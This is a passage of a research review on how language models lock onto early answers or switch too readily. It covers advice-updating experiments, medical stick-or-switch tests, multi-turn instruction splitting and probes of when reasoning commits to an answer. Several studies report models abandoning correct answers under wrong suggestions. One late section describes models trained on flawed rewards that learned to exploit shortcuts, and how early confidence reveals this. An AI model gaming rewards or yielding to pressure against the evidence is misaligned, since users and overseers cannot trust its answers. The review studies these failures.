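Seeing its own answer made Gemma overconfident by 21 points, although the answer contained no new information. Averaged over the three kinds of advice, Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when that answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden.

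Gemma also overreacted to disagreement. Suppose it is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to 63%, so it should keep its answer. When its answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence fell 2.58 times as far as it should have on average. In this example, its confidence would fall to about 37%, and it would switch answers. It reacted almost correctly to advice that agreed with its answer, with its confidence moving 1.1 times as far as it should have.

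Gemma overreacted most clearly to worthless advice. The prompt stated how often the adviser was right on a two-way question, and an adviser who is right 50% of the time is no better than a coin toss. A rational agent would switch answers only if its initial confidence was below the adviser's accuracy. But when the 50% adviser disagreed, Gemma switched about half the time even if its initial confidence had been 77%. With advisers who were right 60% and 70% of the time, it switched about half the time at initial confidences of 92% and 96%. Gemma nearly always switched when its confidence was slightly below these levels and usually kept its answer when it was slightly above them.

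The two biases partly cancelled when Gemma could see its answer and the adviser disagreed. Its final confidence was then only 9 points too high. An experiment with only that condition would have made its updating look nearly right, even though it was both overrating its own answer and overreacting to the advice.

Further experiments ruled out some simple explanations for why Gemma sticks to an answer it can see. If it were just copying, it would also stick to a wrong answer that the researchers had presented as its own. On an easy task, picking the even number out of two, it changed these planted answers 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for answers it had actually given. The effect also disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden.

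That last result makes the bias hard to defend, because Gemma gave no weight to another model's answer. A person who has forgotten how they reached an answer might reasonably treat it as a clue, but another model's answer should be a better clue than Gemma's own because it adds an independent opinion.

GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their answers more often when they could see them. All of these models are now old, and the experiment used trivia questions with a single piece of advice. Advice also proposes an answer directly, so the model doesn't have to interpret it as it would a laboratory result.

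### How far one finding should move a diagnosis

Medical schools use script concordance tests to assess how people interpret findings. As *Effects of two different instructional formats on scores and reliability* describes it, the test presents a patient and a possible diagnosis, then adds a new finding. The test taker marks on a five-point scale whether the finding makes the diagnosis more likely, less likely or neither. For example, a doctor who suspects a blood clot in the lung might learn that the patient has just taken a long flight. Usually, the answer that most of an expert panel chose earns full marks, and less popular answers earn part marks.

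McCoy and colleagues (2025) gave 750 of these questions to ten language models and compared the results with those of 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview scored 52.1%. Models with extra reasoning training matched or beat the students on several of the exams but did worse than senior residents and attending physicians.

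The models chose the ends of the scale too often and failed to recognize when a finding should change nothing. These errors are overreactions, so they suggest over-switching rather than lock-in. PcMED Project suggests that training models to reason step by step may make them less flexible, but the scores are inconclusive. In an earlier round with four models, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, the reasoning model o1-preview scored lower than GPT-4o (58.5% against 63.6%), but o3, also a reasoning model, came first in the later round.

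A script concordance score measures agreement with experts, which can differ from correct updating. If the panel's doctors were too cautious, a model that followed Bayes' rule perfectly would lose marks for changing its estimates more than they did. Each question also stands alone, so a model that overreacts to every finding on this test could still be too slow to abandon a diagnosis it had supported for ten turns.

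### The same evidence in a different order

Bayes' rule multiplies likelihoods together, so the order of the findings does not affect the final probabilities. In the example with three diseases, each disease ends up with the same probability whichever test comes first. Psychologists call it a primacy effect when a person gives too much weight to early evidence, and a recency effect when a person gives too much weight to late evidence.

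*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) placed one piece of evidence first, fourth, seventh or tenth in a list and filled the other nine places with the same neutral material. Four of the models it tested, including Qwen3 with and without written reasoning, changed their beliefs more when the evidence came first. The effect was largest in a classifier, the only model that did not have to write its probability as text. Writing probabilities as text therefore can't be the only cause of the bias.

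*Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) likewise found that Gemma 4 consistently favored items near the start of a list. The effect's size varied at least fivefold with the prompt's wording, so a single figure for a model's primacy effect would mean little.

The order in which evidence arrives can also affect a model's final beliefs. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) gave a language model a series of observations and tracked its predictions and confidence. The language model's final state depended on the order of the observations, while a conventional statistical model reached the same state regardless. When uninformative observations came first, the language model stayed confident for longer while learning little.

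A primacy effect makes lock-in more likely, since later evidence has to be stronger to overcome what came first. A model can underweight late findings and still give way when someone disagrees, so this effect is compatible with Gemma 3's overreaction to advice that also came late. The order experiments moved evidence around among neutral items, whereas the adviser directly contradicted the model.

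### Giving up a right answer

*Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests how well 17 models resist wrong suggestions. Its "stick-or-switch" design turns a multiple-choice medical question into a conversation. The model first chooses between the right answer and one wrong answer. If it chooses correctly, it gets the remaining wrong answers one at a time, and each time it must stick to its original answer or switch.

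Another version of the test initially left out the right answer, so the correct first response was "none of the above". The next turn offered either the right answer, which the model should adopt, or another wrong one, which it should refuse. The table shows results for six models on MedQA, in percent.

| Model | Correct with all options at once | Kept the right answer to the end | Adopted a wrong suggestion after "none of the above" | Adopted the right suggestion after "none of the above" |
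|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5 | 89.8 | 4.2 | 93.1 |
| GPT-4o | 85.5 | 80.0 | 15.4 | 92.0 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 72.4 | 70.8 | 28.7 | 85.0 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 73.6 | 56.3 | 38.5 | 91.8 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 64.6 | 42.6 | 35.8 | 79.5 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 70.2 | 5.9 | 49.2 | 47.7 |

Guo and colleagues call the difference between the first two columns a "conversation tax". Across all 17 models, it averaged 16.4 percentage points on MedQA. GPT-5.2, the newest model, lost less than one point.

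Three Qwen-3 models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, account for much of the average loss. They kept the right answer about 6% of the time on MedQA and 13% on the other two question sets. Tossing a coin at each turn would give similar results, about 6% over MedQA's four turns and 13% over the other sets' three. The smaller Qwen-3 4B kept the right answer 57.2% of the time, so the larger versions may have had trouble with the answer format. Without those three models, the average loss on MedQA is 7.5 points.

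The same models are the clearest examples of what Guo and colleagues call blind switching, in which a model adopts right and wrong suggestions about equally often. Five of the 17 models did this on MedQA: the three from Qwen-3 and two very small ones. The other 12 adopted right suggestions at least 10 points more often than wrong ones. Most of these 12 accepted suggestions too easily, but they still responded to the content.

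The models abandoned "none of the above" more often than they abandoned a right answer. GPT-5.2 kept it through every wrong suggestion in 69.5% of MedQA questions, and GPT-4o did so in 41.0%. Guo and colleagues also compare these rates with a baseline in which all options were shown at once, but their baseline figures are identical to those for choosing the right answer, so the reported drops are unreliable. The models also had to answer without reasoning first, and might have resisted the wrong suggestions better if allowed to reason.

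*When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) tested nine frontier models under escalating pressure in clinical conversations and found that models with a high rate of correct first diagnoses did not necessarily keep them.

In these experiments, models were too reluctant to change their own answer when they could see it and nobody challenged it, and their beliefs became more fixed as they reasoned by themselves. They switched too readily when someone proposed an alternative, especially if they had started out unsure or had declined to choose. A test that only challenges right answers will therefore detect over-switching but not lock-in, and one that only adds neutral information may do the reverse.

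### Losing the diagnosis without being pushed

A model may also drop a right answer when nobody disagrees with it. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, received evidence in stages for 50 cases derived from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It named the right diagnosis at some stage in 90% of cases but finished with it in only 60%. This pattern is called "convergence regression". The proposed explanation is that the model associates later evidence with a different disease and abandons the correct diagnosis. A structured prompt closed the gap between the two percentages but lowered the accuracy of the model's first choice.

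The percentages may be based on fewer than 50 cases per condition. The experiment had 150 runs across three conditions, but its published matrix contains 210 scores, enough for only 30 runs at seven scores each. The main percentages are all multiples of ten, which is consistent with ten cases per condition.

Some of the lost diagnoses may also have been reasonable changes of mind. In the example with three diseases, if the patient really has B, a perfect Bayesian would move from A to B and then, after the second positive test, to C, dropping the right diagnosis without making a mistake. A model that often changes its leading diagnosis also has more chances to name the right one along the way. To show that Claude switched too readily, one would need to know whether the later findings justified the change.

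Fang and colleagues found that this happened much less often in MINT, where findings also arrive without anyone arguing. GPT-5-mini rarely gave up a right answer there. But MINT shows the answer options from the start, which may help a model keep track of the right one, and the journal's cases are harder.

Most models that lost a correct diagnosis in the blood-cancer cases of Braitsch and colleagues had only failed to name the subtype and had not switched to another disease. The results therefore resemble convergence regression on a larger scale only at first glance. The losses ranged from two of 11 correct first diagnoses for GPT-5.2 to five of six for Qwen3 Next 80B. In one case, a chronic leukemia had turned into an aggressive lymphoma, and the later rounds added detail about the patient's outlook without requiring a more specific diagnosis. All 30 models that began with the right diagnosis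 there still had it at the end.

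## Keeping an early interpretation after it has been corrected

A chatbot has to infer what a user wants, and each later message adds evidence. Lin and colleagues give the example of a user who writes, "Help me polish this memo for tomorrow's review." The assistant takes "review" to mean a board meeting and writes for executives, with strategic framing and an optimistic tone. The user then explains that the review is an engineering postmortem and that the memo must say why a rollout failed.

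The assistant can patch the board version of the memo by adding root causes and steps to prevent a repeat. The patched memo covers what the user asked for, but it still presents the failure as a learning experience and stays vague about operational details. The assistant can instead rewrite the memo from the user's draft, choosing the content and tone for engineers. If the board version left out which system failed and when, patching can't restore those facts, because they aren't in the text the assistant is editing.

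Lin and colleagues use the term *old-hypothesis contamination* for traces of an earlier interpretation that remain in the final output after a clarification has ruled that interpretation out. The traces can be in wording, meaning or structure. They are a mild form of lock-in, since the model may accept the correction and act on most of it.

### Splitting an instruction across turns

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that models handle piecemeal requests badly. The study split 600 complete instructions into pieces. One math problem asks how long Jay needs to get 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and gives the numbers later. A model that answers before it is given the melting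 rate will say three hours, and must then change its answer to five.

GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction per turn. Fifteen models did six kinds of tasks: Python functions, database queries, software tool calls, math problems, table captions and document summaries. Each model attempted each instruction ten times per condition.

The models performed 39% worse on average, in relative terms, when they received the instruction in pieces over several messages. When they received all the pieces as a bulleted list in one message, they kept 95.1% of their original performance, so rewording the instruction explains little of the loss.

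The scoring also favored the split conversations. A conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer, and otherwise received the score of its best attempt (Laban et al., 2026, conference version). The model could make several attempts and could not lose marks by abandoning a correct answer, so doing that did not cause the drop.

Laban and colleagues divide the loss into two parts. *Aptitude* is the 90th percentile of a model's ten scores on an instruction, roughly its best run. *Unreliability* is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the 90th percentile fell from 83 to 71 and the 10th from 70 to 20.

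They conclude that models mainly lose reliability, not ability, but their measures favor that conclusion. On four of the six tasks, each run either passes or fails. A model that always solves a problem has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 0. If splitting the instruction cuts its success to five runs in ten, its aptitude stays at 100 and its unreliability rises to 100, so the entire loss counts as unreliability. The pattern also varies with the task. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), models that answered split questions from memory lost aptitude but did not become less reliable, while models that could retrieve documents kept their aptitude but became less reliable.

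On the math and Python tasks, Laban and colleagues also found that conversations scored 30.9 on average if the model first attempted a full answer in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 if it waited until the last fifth. They suggest that early answers contain guesses about missing details, which later conflict with what the user says. However, a correct answer ends the conversation, so if the researchers counted only the turns that took place, a model that was right on its first attempt would tend to count as having answered late, even if it answered after only a few turns.

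The length of the answers is more direct evidence that models keep parts of earlier attempts. Correct Python functions were 27% longer when the instruction was split across a conversation than when it was given all at once, and correct database queries were 14% longer. Patching an earlier answer instead of starting over would produce this kind of extra code, although the two sets of correct answers may not cover the same problems.

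Laban and colleagues took 31 instructions that divide into eight pieces and varied how many messages each was spread across. GPT-4o's 10th-percentile score fell from 81 with one message to 38 with two and 19 with eight. The researchers say that the number of pieces makes no major difference to reliability, but this score halved between two messages and eight.

### Restating everything

Laban and colleagues also tested whether repeating the user's information would help. In one version, each new message repeated all the earlier pieces. In another, a final message told the model that its previous answers were wrong, listed every piece and asked it to try again. The table shows the percentage of pass-or-fail tasks that each of two models solved.

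| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Split across turns | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Split, repeating earlier pieces each turn | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| Split, then everything restated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

GPT-4o failed in 40.9% of the ordinary split conversations. The final restatement raised its success rate by 17.5 percentage points, preventing about 43% of the failures, assuming those conversations would otherwise have failed at the same rate. Given the same list in a new conversation, GPT-4o answered correctly 90.9% of the time. That is 31.8 points higher than in the split conversations, so a new conversation would have prevented at least 78% of the failures (31.8 of 40.9 points), even if it also succeeded wherever the split conversation did. For GPT-4o-mini, the restatement prevented 32% of failures, and a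 new conversation would have prevented at least 69%.

This is the study's best evidence of lock-in. The last message contained everything the model needed and rejected its earlier answers, yet the model did much worse when the old conversation was above that message. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to ask the model to collect all their requirements, and then to paste the result into a new chat.

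### The model's own replies

The old conversation contains both the user's scattered messages and the model's replies, and either could lower performance. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) separated the two effects, using the same six kinds of task and some newer models. On a scale from 0 to 1, splitting the instruction lowered scores by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5, 0.193 for GPT-4o and 0.224 for Qwen3-14B. Laban's rerun also found a smaller but still large loss in newer models. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average drop was 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

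Li and colleagues then replaced all of a model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had it write its final answer again. Scores rose by only 0.027 on average, about 15% of the average loss across their five models. They rose by 0.223 for calls to software tools but fell by 0.133 for Python functions, perhaps because the earlier replies contained useful code as well as bad assumptions. Among conversations graded pass or fail, 50.9% of failures became passes and 14.7% of passes became failures.

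The small average gain suggests that a model's reliance on its own replies causes only part of the 39% drop. The rest may come from difficulty combining requirements from several messages.

Replacing one reply at a time appeared to have a larger effect. Li and colleagues chose 237 conversations in which splitting the instruction had lowered the score. In 48.4% of those scored as pass or fail, replacing just one reply turned failure into success. But each conversation had about six replies to try, and rerunning a conversation can change the result even without an edit, so 48.4% overstates how many failures individual replies cause. In a smaller test with Qwen3-14B, replacing a reply raised the score by 0.085 more than rerunning the unedited conversation, so individual replies do cause some failures.

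### Ambiguity first or clarification first

*Found in Conversation* (2026) points out that in tests like Laban's, each new piece only adds information. The only thing to correct is therefore the model's own guess. Lin and colleagues tested correction more directly, with 290 main tasks in writing, planning and coding. Each had an ambiguous request and a clarification that settled what the user meant. Two models got this information all at once, with the clarification first, or with the ambiguous request first.

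| | Gemini-2.5-Pro success | Gemini-2.5-Flash success |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | 54.2% | 62.3% |
| Clarification first | 50.0% | 55.4% |
| Ambiguity first | 42.8% | 45.7% |

Pro's success was 7.2 points lower, and Flash's 9.7 points lower, when the ambiguity came first than when the clarification came first. Pro met about 74% of the explicit requirements in all three versions, so ignoring stated requirements cannot explain its lower success.

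Leftover traces of the first interpretation could explain the failures, but Lin and colleagues report that this contamination did not consistently rise with the failures in this experiment. Pro also failed on 45.8% of the tasks when it got everything at once, and a misreading in an earlier turn cannot explain those failures.

### Traces in writing, plans and code

Contamination was highest in code. The first two columns below come from conversations in which the ambiguity came first. The last two come from a separate test of whether models acknowledged a correction and whether they changed their work.

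| | Success | Average contamination score | Acknowledged correction | Revised work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 69.3% | 0.125 | 84.0% | 94.3% |
| Planning | 37.5% | 0.141 | 96.4% | 93.3% |
| Coding | 24.4% | 0.256 | 93.5% | 86.4% |

Lin and colleagues argue that an early assumption is harder to remove from code because other parts of the program depend on it. If a program assumes that each customer has one address, for example, that assumption may affect the stored data, the functions that read it and the checks on new entries. Changing one function leaves the assumption in place elsewhere. But they don't report how often models succeeded at each kind of task with full information, so the coding tasks may simply have been harder.

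The contamination scores are also low. Lin and colleagues report the share of answers that scored 2 or more, which suggests that the judge gave whole-number scores. If so, an average of 0.256 means that at most about 26% of the coding answers contained any trace of the old interpretation. Since 75.6% of the coding answers failed, at least half of all coding answers failed without a detectable trace, so contamination, even if real, may account for only a minority of the failures.

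The acknowledgment figures show a similar gap between what models wrote about a correction and what they did. In coding, models acknowledged the correction 7.1 percentage points more often than they revised their work, so between 7.1% and 13.6% of responses must have acknowledged it without making the revision. In writing, models revised their work more often than they acknowledged the correction, because they often made the change without mentioning it.

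Gemini-2.5-Pro judged all the answers, including its own. It gave Flash higher success rates than itself, so it showed no obvious favoritism. But a judge from the same family as the model it is judging may misread an ambiguous request the same way that model does, and so miss the traces. Both models date from 2025. Lin and colleagues recommend repeating the tests with other model families and human judges.

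### Summaries that settle an open question

A summary of a long conversation can omit uncertainty, for example by turning "a memo for a review, type unclear" into "a memo for a board review." Lin and colleagues found that 62.5% of summaries presented an open question as settled, while 37.5% kept it open. These percentages are consistent with a sample as small as 40 summaries. Only 5% of the summaries contained the wrong interpretation, so most of those that presented the question as settled did not adopt that interpretation.

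Replacing the full conversation with a summary raised the contamination score from 0.177 to 0.228, but it raised success from 43.2% to 48.7%. A running record that had to state one current interpretation raised contamination further, to 0.295, and success was 44.6%, still higher than with the full conversation. If contamination were the main cause of failure, success should have fallen in both cases. Summaries may help by removing clutter, which may outweigh the harm from extra contamination.

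### Forgetting, recency and weak instruction following

Forgetting is a poor explanation for Lin and colleagues' results. The clarifications were short and recent, and the models usually acknowledged them. In a small test, telling the model to discard its earlier assumptions also removed the measured traces of them. Laban's conversations were short too, usually under 8,000 tokens and always under 20,000, but the models neglected some messages in the middle. When they summarized documents that had arrived over eight turns, 20% of their citations were to documents from the last turn, compared with 8% for the second turn and 8% for the third.

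A recency effect would predict the opposite of what Lin and colleagues found. Models would do best when the ambiguous request comes first, because the clarification is then the latest message. Li and colleagues also found almost no relationship between how close a reply was to the end of a conversation and how much replacing it helped. A primacy effect would fit Lin's results, but it is hard to distinguish from models keeping their first interpretation.

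*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes Laban's results to a gap between what users mean and what models infer, rather than to a lack of ability. This explanation is compatible with lock-in, since the model may be failing to give up a wrong inference about what the user meant.

Weak instruction following is harder to rule out. In *Dead text or binding clause?*, Zhu (2026) told models to add several empty helper functions to a Python program, then withdrew one of these requirements. A program checked the code, so the results did not depend on a model's judgment. Qwen3-8B still included the withdrawn function 1.1% of the time when there had been two requirements and 40.3% of the time when there had been eight. Models occasionally added the function next to a comment saying they had removed it.

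Qwen3-8B wrote code only once, at the end of a script that contained only the user's messages, so it had no earlier work of its own to repeat. The error looks like contamination, but the model more likely had trouble keeping track of many instructions. Zhu found no sign that the problem grew as the conversation went on. Two stronger models, Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2.7 Code, never included the withdrawn function in about 600 attempts each.

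### Changing the goal partway through a task

Laban expects larger losses when users change their minds, and current agents have to handle such changes mid-task. *DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave web-browsing agents 181 tasks in which the user revised the request partway through. A user looking for a daytime flight might add that it must be nonstop, or ask for an overnight flight instead. Claude Opus 5.5 met every requirement in 36.5% of tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol in 28.2% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 42.5%. Right after a revision, the five agents in the study responded appropriately 67% to 69% of the time.

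These rates don't show how often an agent stuck to the old goal, because the tasks had about seven requirements on average and would be hard even without revisions. Comparing kinds of revision is more informative, because agents that have trouble abandoning a goal should do worse when the user replaces a requirement than when the user only adds one. All five agents did worse with replacements in tasks based on the Online-Mind2Web benchmark, where Claude satisfied 70% of requirements on average with replacements and 86% with additions. But all five did better with replacements in tasks based on the Mind2Web 2 benchmark, where Claude satisfied 57% with replacements and 48% with additions. The tasks with replacements were not the same as the tasks with additions, so their difficulty may matter more than the kind of revision.

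Zhang and colleagues also tried two ways of starting again after a revision. Results improved when they rewrote the user's messages as one up-to-date instruction and left the browser as it was. Resetting the browser made results worse, probably because the agent lost searches and pages that were still useful for the new goal.

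## How early commitment arises inside a model's reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Because each token depends on the text before it, a guess in the first few sentences can make later sentences more likely to agree with it. Researchers can test this explanation for premature commitment by changing the early text.

In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave two models the start of a solution to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. They took this start from the model's own summary of a correct solution and removed the sentences that stated the final answer. In a second version, they also changed any remaining mention of the answer by 1 or 10. The model then continued from the word "Alternatively".

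A wrong number in text planted early in the models' reasoning reduced accuracy from 94.8% to 28.5% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and from 71.4% to 37.0% for Qwen3-8B. Nothing else in the text differed, so the early error caused the loss. But the planted text was a nearly complete solution, and models may abandon an ordinary first guess more easily. In unedited reasoning, the first model was about 40% less accurate when its first step pointed to a wrong answer. Difficult problems could cause both early and late errors, but the gap remained among problems of roughly similar difficulty.

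A reply format might have a similar effect if it makes the model choose before it explains. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes a question whose right answer was to drive. An open-weight model recommended walking in 95% of the replies that made a choice. When the format included an early "Action:" slot, all 20 sampled replies were wrong, but so were 17 of 20 without added instructions, and that difference is too small to attribute to the format.

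Conditioning on its own text can also help a model correct an early error rather than reinforce it. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B lists of 64 numbers drawn from a bell curve and asked them to continue the lists. When the true mean was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9, but its later numbers moved back toward 10.

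In another task, the same models listed 60 random guesses of people's heights. As the list grew, the models' internal states better predicted the numbers they were about to write, which Yan and colleagues interpret as the models following a plan more closely. Some of this improvement may come from repetition, since the models always chose the most likely token and could have fallen into a pattern.

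### The lock-in model

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, turn the idea of a self-reinforcing guess into a theory with three stages:

1. The language model draws an initial hypothesis, h₀, from the answers it considers likely given the question q.
2. It writes its reasoning one token at a time. Each token Rₜ comes from the distribution P(Rₜ | q, h₀, R₁, …, Rₜ₋₁), so it depends on h₀ as well as on the question and the earlier reasoning.
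3. It gives an answer and a confidence based on the question and the finished reasoning.

A real language model does not draw the hypothesis h₀ as a separate step, so Hiremath and Hiremath assume that its first few tokens play that role. They also assume that tokens supporting h₀ become no less likely as the reasoning goes on, that confidence rises with the share of supporting tokens, and that the answer is right only if h₀ was right. These assumptions nearly guarantee their conclusion that longer reasoning raises confidence without raising accuracy.

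Hiremath and Hiremath asked Llama-3.1-8B to answer 47 trick questions, with four different instructions about how much to reason, and then asked how confident it was. They report accuracy and the gap between confidence and accuracy, which add up to the average confidence. The experiment did not test the stages, because it did not measure the initial hypothesis or how many tokens supported it.

| Instruction | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap (percentage points) |
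|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 46.1% | 95.4% | 49.3 |
| Reason for two or three sentences | 73.2% | 98.1% | 24.9 |
| Solve step by step | 65.3% | 98.9% | 33.6 |
| Try several approaches and check | 73.9% | 98.4% | 24.5 |

These results mostly count against the theory. Accuracy was 28 points higher with the longest reasoning than with none, and the gap was half as large. The only change in the predicted direction was from brief to step-by-step reasoning, where the gap grew by 8.7 points, almost entirely because accuracy fell. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that real models can revise a hypothesis partway through.

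In another cited example, a model was told that all A are B and all B are C, then asked whether all C are A. It wrongly answered yes with full confidence, both without reasoning and with brief reasoning. But the two answers came from separate conversations, so the first could not have influenced the second. The model may have made the same mistake twice.

The data have other problems. Only 42% of the responses in the study contained a usable answer and confidence, and models may have given unusable responses more often when they were unsure. Hiremath and Hiremath also report calibration errors of 0.015 to 0.104 for Llama-3.1-8B. Calibration error is the average distance between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers, so it cannot be smaller than the overall gap between the two if both figures come from the same responses.

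### When the answer stops changing

To see whether a hypothesis persists, researchers need to know what a model would answer partway through its reasoning. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, used forced answer completion. They let the model finish, then cut its reasoning back to the first sentence, added an end-of-reasoning marker and the opening of an answer, and recorded what the model wrote next. They repeated this with the cut after each later sentence, and once with no reasoning.

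The result is a sequence of answers, such as C, C, B, C, D, D, D. The answer settles at its last change, here from C to D. Datta and colleagues also smoothed the sequences to remove brief changes like the single B.

On average across four very different kinds of task, the small model Qwen3-4B changed its answer in only 32% of queries and wrote about 760 more tokens after the last change. The table shows how often the answer changed after smoothing.

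| Task | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | GPT-OSS-20B (high effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 33.0% | 26.9% | 36.4% |
| Numeric answer | 76.5% | 62.5% | 85.4% |
| Search query | 37.0% | 19.8% | 2.7% |
| Choice of tool | 1.2% | 0.0% | 3.9% |

With a different mix of tasks, the 32% could have been anywhere from about 1% to 77%. The 760 tokens also appear to be an average over only the queries where the answer changed. If so, the 856-token figure for choosing a tool comes from about 12 queries out of 1,000.

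An early answer to an easy question is not an error. Reasoning mattered more on numeric questions, where answers changed more, than on multiple-choice questions. Without reasoning, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by about 60 percentage points on the numeric questions and 15 on the multiple-choice ones.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, the model's accuracy was 5.2%, but its forced answer never changed on 39.2% of questions. The model therefore gave the same wrong answer from beginning to end on at least 34% of questions. This could be lock-in, but the model may also have lacked the knowledge to find a better answer. A forced answer also does not show how sure the model is.

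A forced prompt can also miss an answer that the model has effectively reached. *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026) reports that an answer may be recoverable from partial reasoning before such a prompt can extract it.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) checked forced answers against a second method in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. The second method used probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict the model's final answer from its internal activations. On MMLU, whose questions mostly test recall, both methods could often predict the final answer from the start of the reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, both began near chance and improved gradually. The models backtracked almost only in responses where the probes showed large shifts in belief, though the backtracking did not reliably coincide with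 the shift. Much of this backtracking therefore probably reflected real uncertainty.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the "commitment boundary", the sentence after which a model's confidence jumps the most. It came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning in Gemma 4 and 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b, depending on the task. The researchers excluded questions that the model answered correctly without reasoning, so easy recall cannot explain these results.

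Before the boundary, gpt-oss-20b sometimes favored a different answer, with an average probability of 0.69, and then dropped it. This contradicts the strict lock-in theory, in which the first hypothesis determines the result. When the model attempted the same problem from scratch, it tended to consider the same intermediate answers, so these answers seem to come more from the problem and the model's habits than from chance differences in early wording.

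Scalena and colleagues argue that text after the boundary has little effect on the answer. When they changed 20% of the numbers in that text, the answer stayed the same 95% of the time, compared with 61% when they changed numbers before the boundary and removed the rest. The comparison is uneven because only in the first case did the model still have its intact derivation in context. The later text still had some effect, since changing half of its numbers altered the answer 28% of the time.

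### Early confidence and flawed reasoning

*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) defines commitment by the answer the model eventually gives, so a model can commit equally early to a right or wrong answer. Determining whether early commitment is harmful requires checking the quality of the reasoning separately.

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, measured how confidence in the final answer changed during reasoning in two models with 32 billion parameters. They cut each piece of reasoning at 11 evenly spaced points, from 0% to 100% of its length, and made the model answer several times from each point. They defined confidence as the share of these answers that matched the model's final answer, and called it premature if it did not rise consistently through the reasoning (a rank correlation with position below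 0.4). Another model, o3-mini, then checked the reasoning for logical flaws.

| Questions | Flaws per response, premature confidence | Flaws per response, gradual confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense (CSQA) | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 2.78 | 2.50 |
| Law school admission test (LSAT) | 5.84 | 4.36 |
| Multi-step stories (MuSR) | 1.14 | 1.05 |

On the commonsense questions, flaws were 2.8 times as common in responses with premature confidence as in the rest, but only 1.1 to 1.3 times as common on the other questions. Even among correct answers to the commonsense questions, 10.0% of responses with premature confidence contained a flaw, compared with 4.8% of the rest.

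In one example, a model was asked what committing murder could prevent someone from doing. It wrote that murder does not prevent a person from going to jail but is likely to cause it, then chose "go to jail". An answer fixed in advance would explain this contradiction.

Another of the paper's examples, which Gai and colleagues count as a contradiction, looks like a false positive. The question asked which ideas a man named James might *not* like. The model reasoned that he would probably favor a "control model", so it sensibly ruled that out and chose "manual" instead.

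Their measure also depends on how confidence changes, regardless of its level. Confidence that fluctuated around 50% for most of the reasoning could count as premature, while confidence that rose steadily from 90% to 100% would not. Their alternative measure has the same weakness because it subtracts late confidence from early confidence.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *When Confidence Rises Too Early* by giving models shortcuts. In one condition, the prompt included the correct answer, supposedly as a professor's opinion. They counted a model's reasoning as a shortcut if the model answered correctly with this hint and incorrectly without it.

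In two other conditions, they trained models on flawed tasks. One task hid the answer in the question's index number, and the other rewarded any answer divisible by 5 as well as the correct one. In mathematics, they could use early confidence to tell a shortcut from honest reasoning 70% to 94% of the time when they measured it by sampling several forced answers. When they asked the model to state its confidence, the figure ranged from 41% to 76%, where 50% is chance.

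This is good evidence that an answer obtained from a hint tends to settle early. But an answer that settles early did not necessarily come from a hint, because a model can also be confident early when it can answer without one.

### Whether training is a cause

A model rewarded only for its final answer gets the same reward for a lucky correct guess as for a careful, correct derivation. This could encourage models to settle on an answer early and explain it afterward. The experiments with flawed rewards support a limited version of this claim, since training taught the models to exploit a shortcut, but ordinary training may have no such shortcut.

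Gai and colleagues argue that ordinary final-answer rewards also make premature confidence worse. They used these rewards to train Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Some versions kept writing out their reasoning, but others stopped and wrote only an equation. When told to explain its thinking, one of the versions that had stopped solved 59% of 100 problems, compared with 98% for a version that had kept reasoning.

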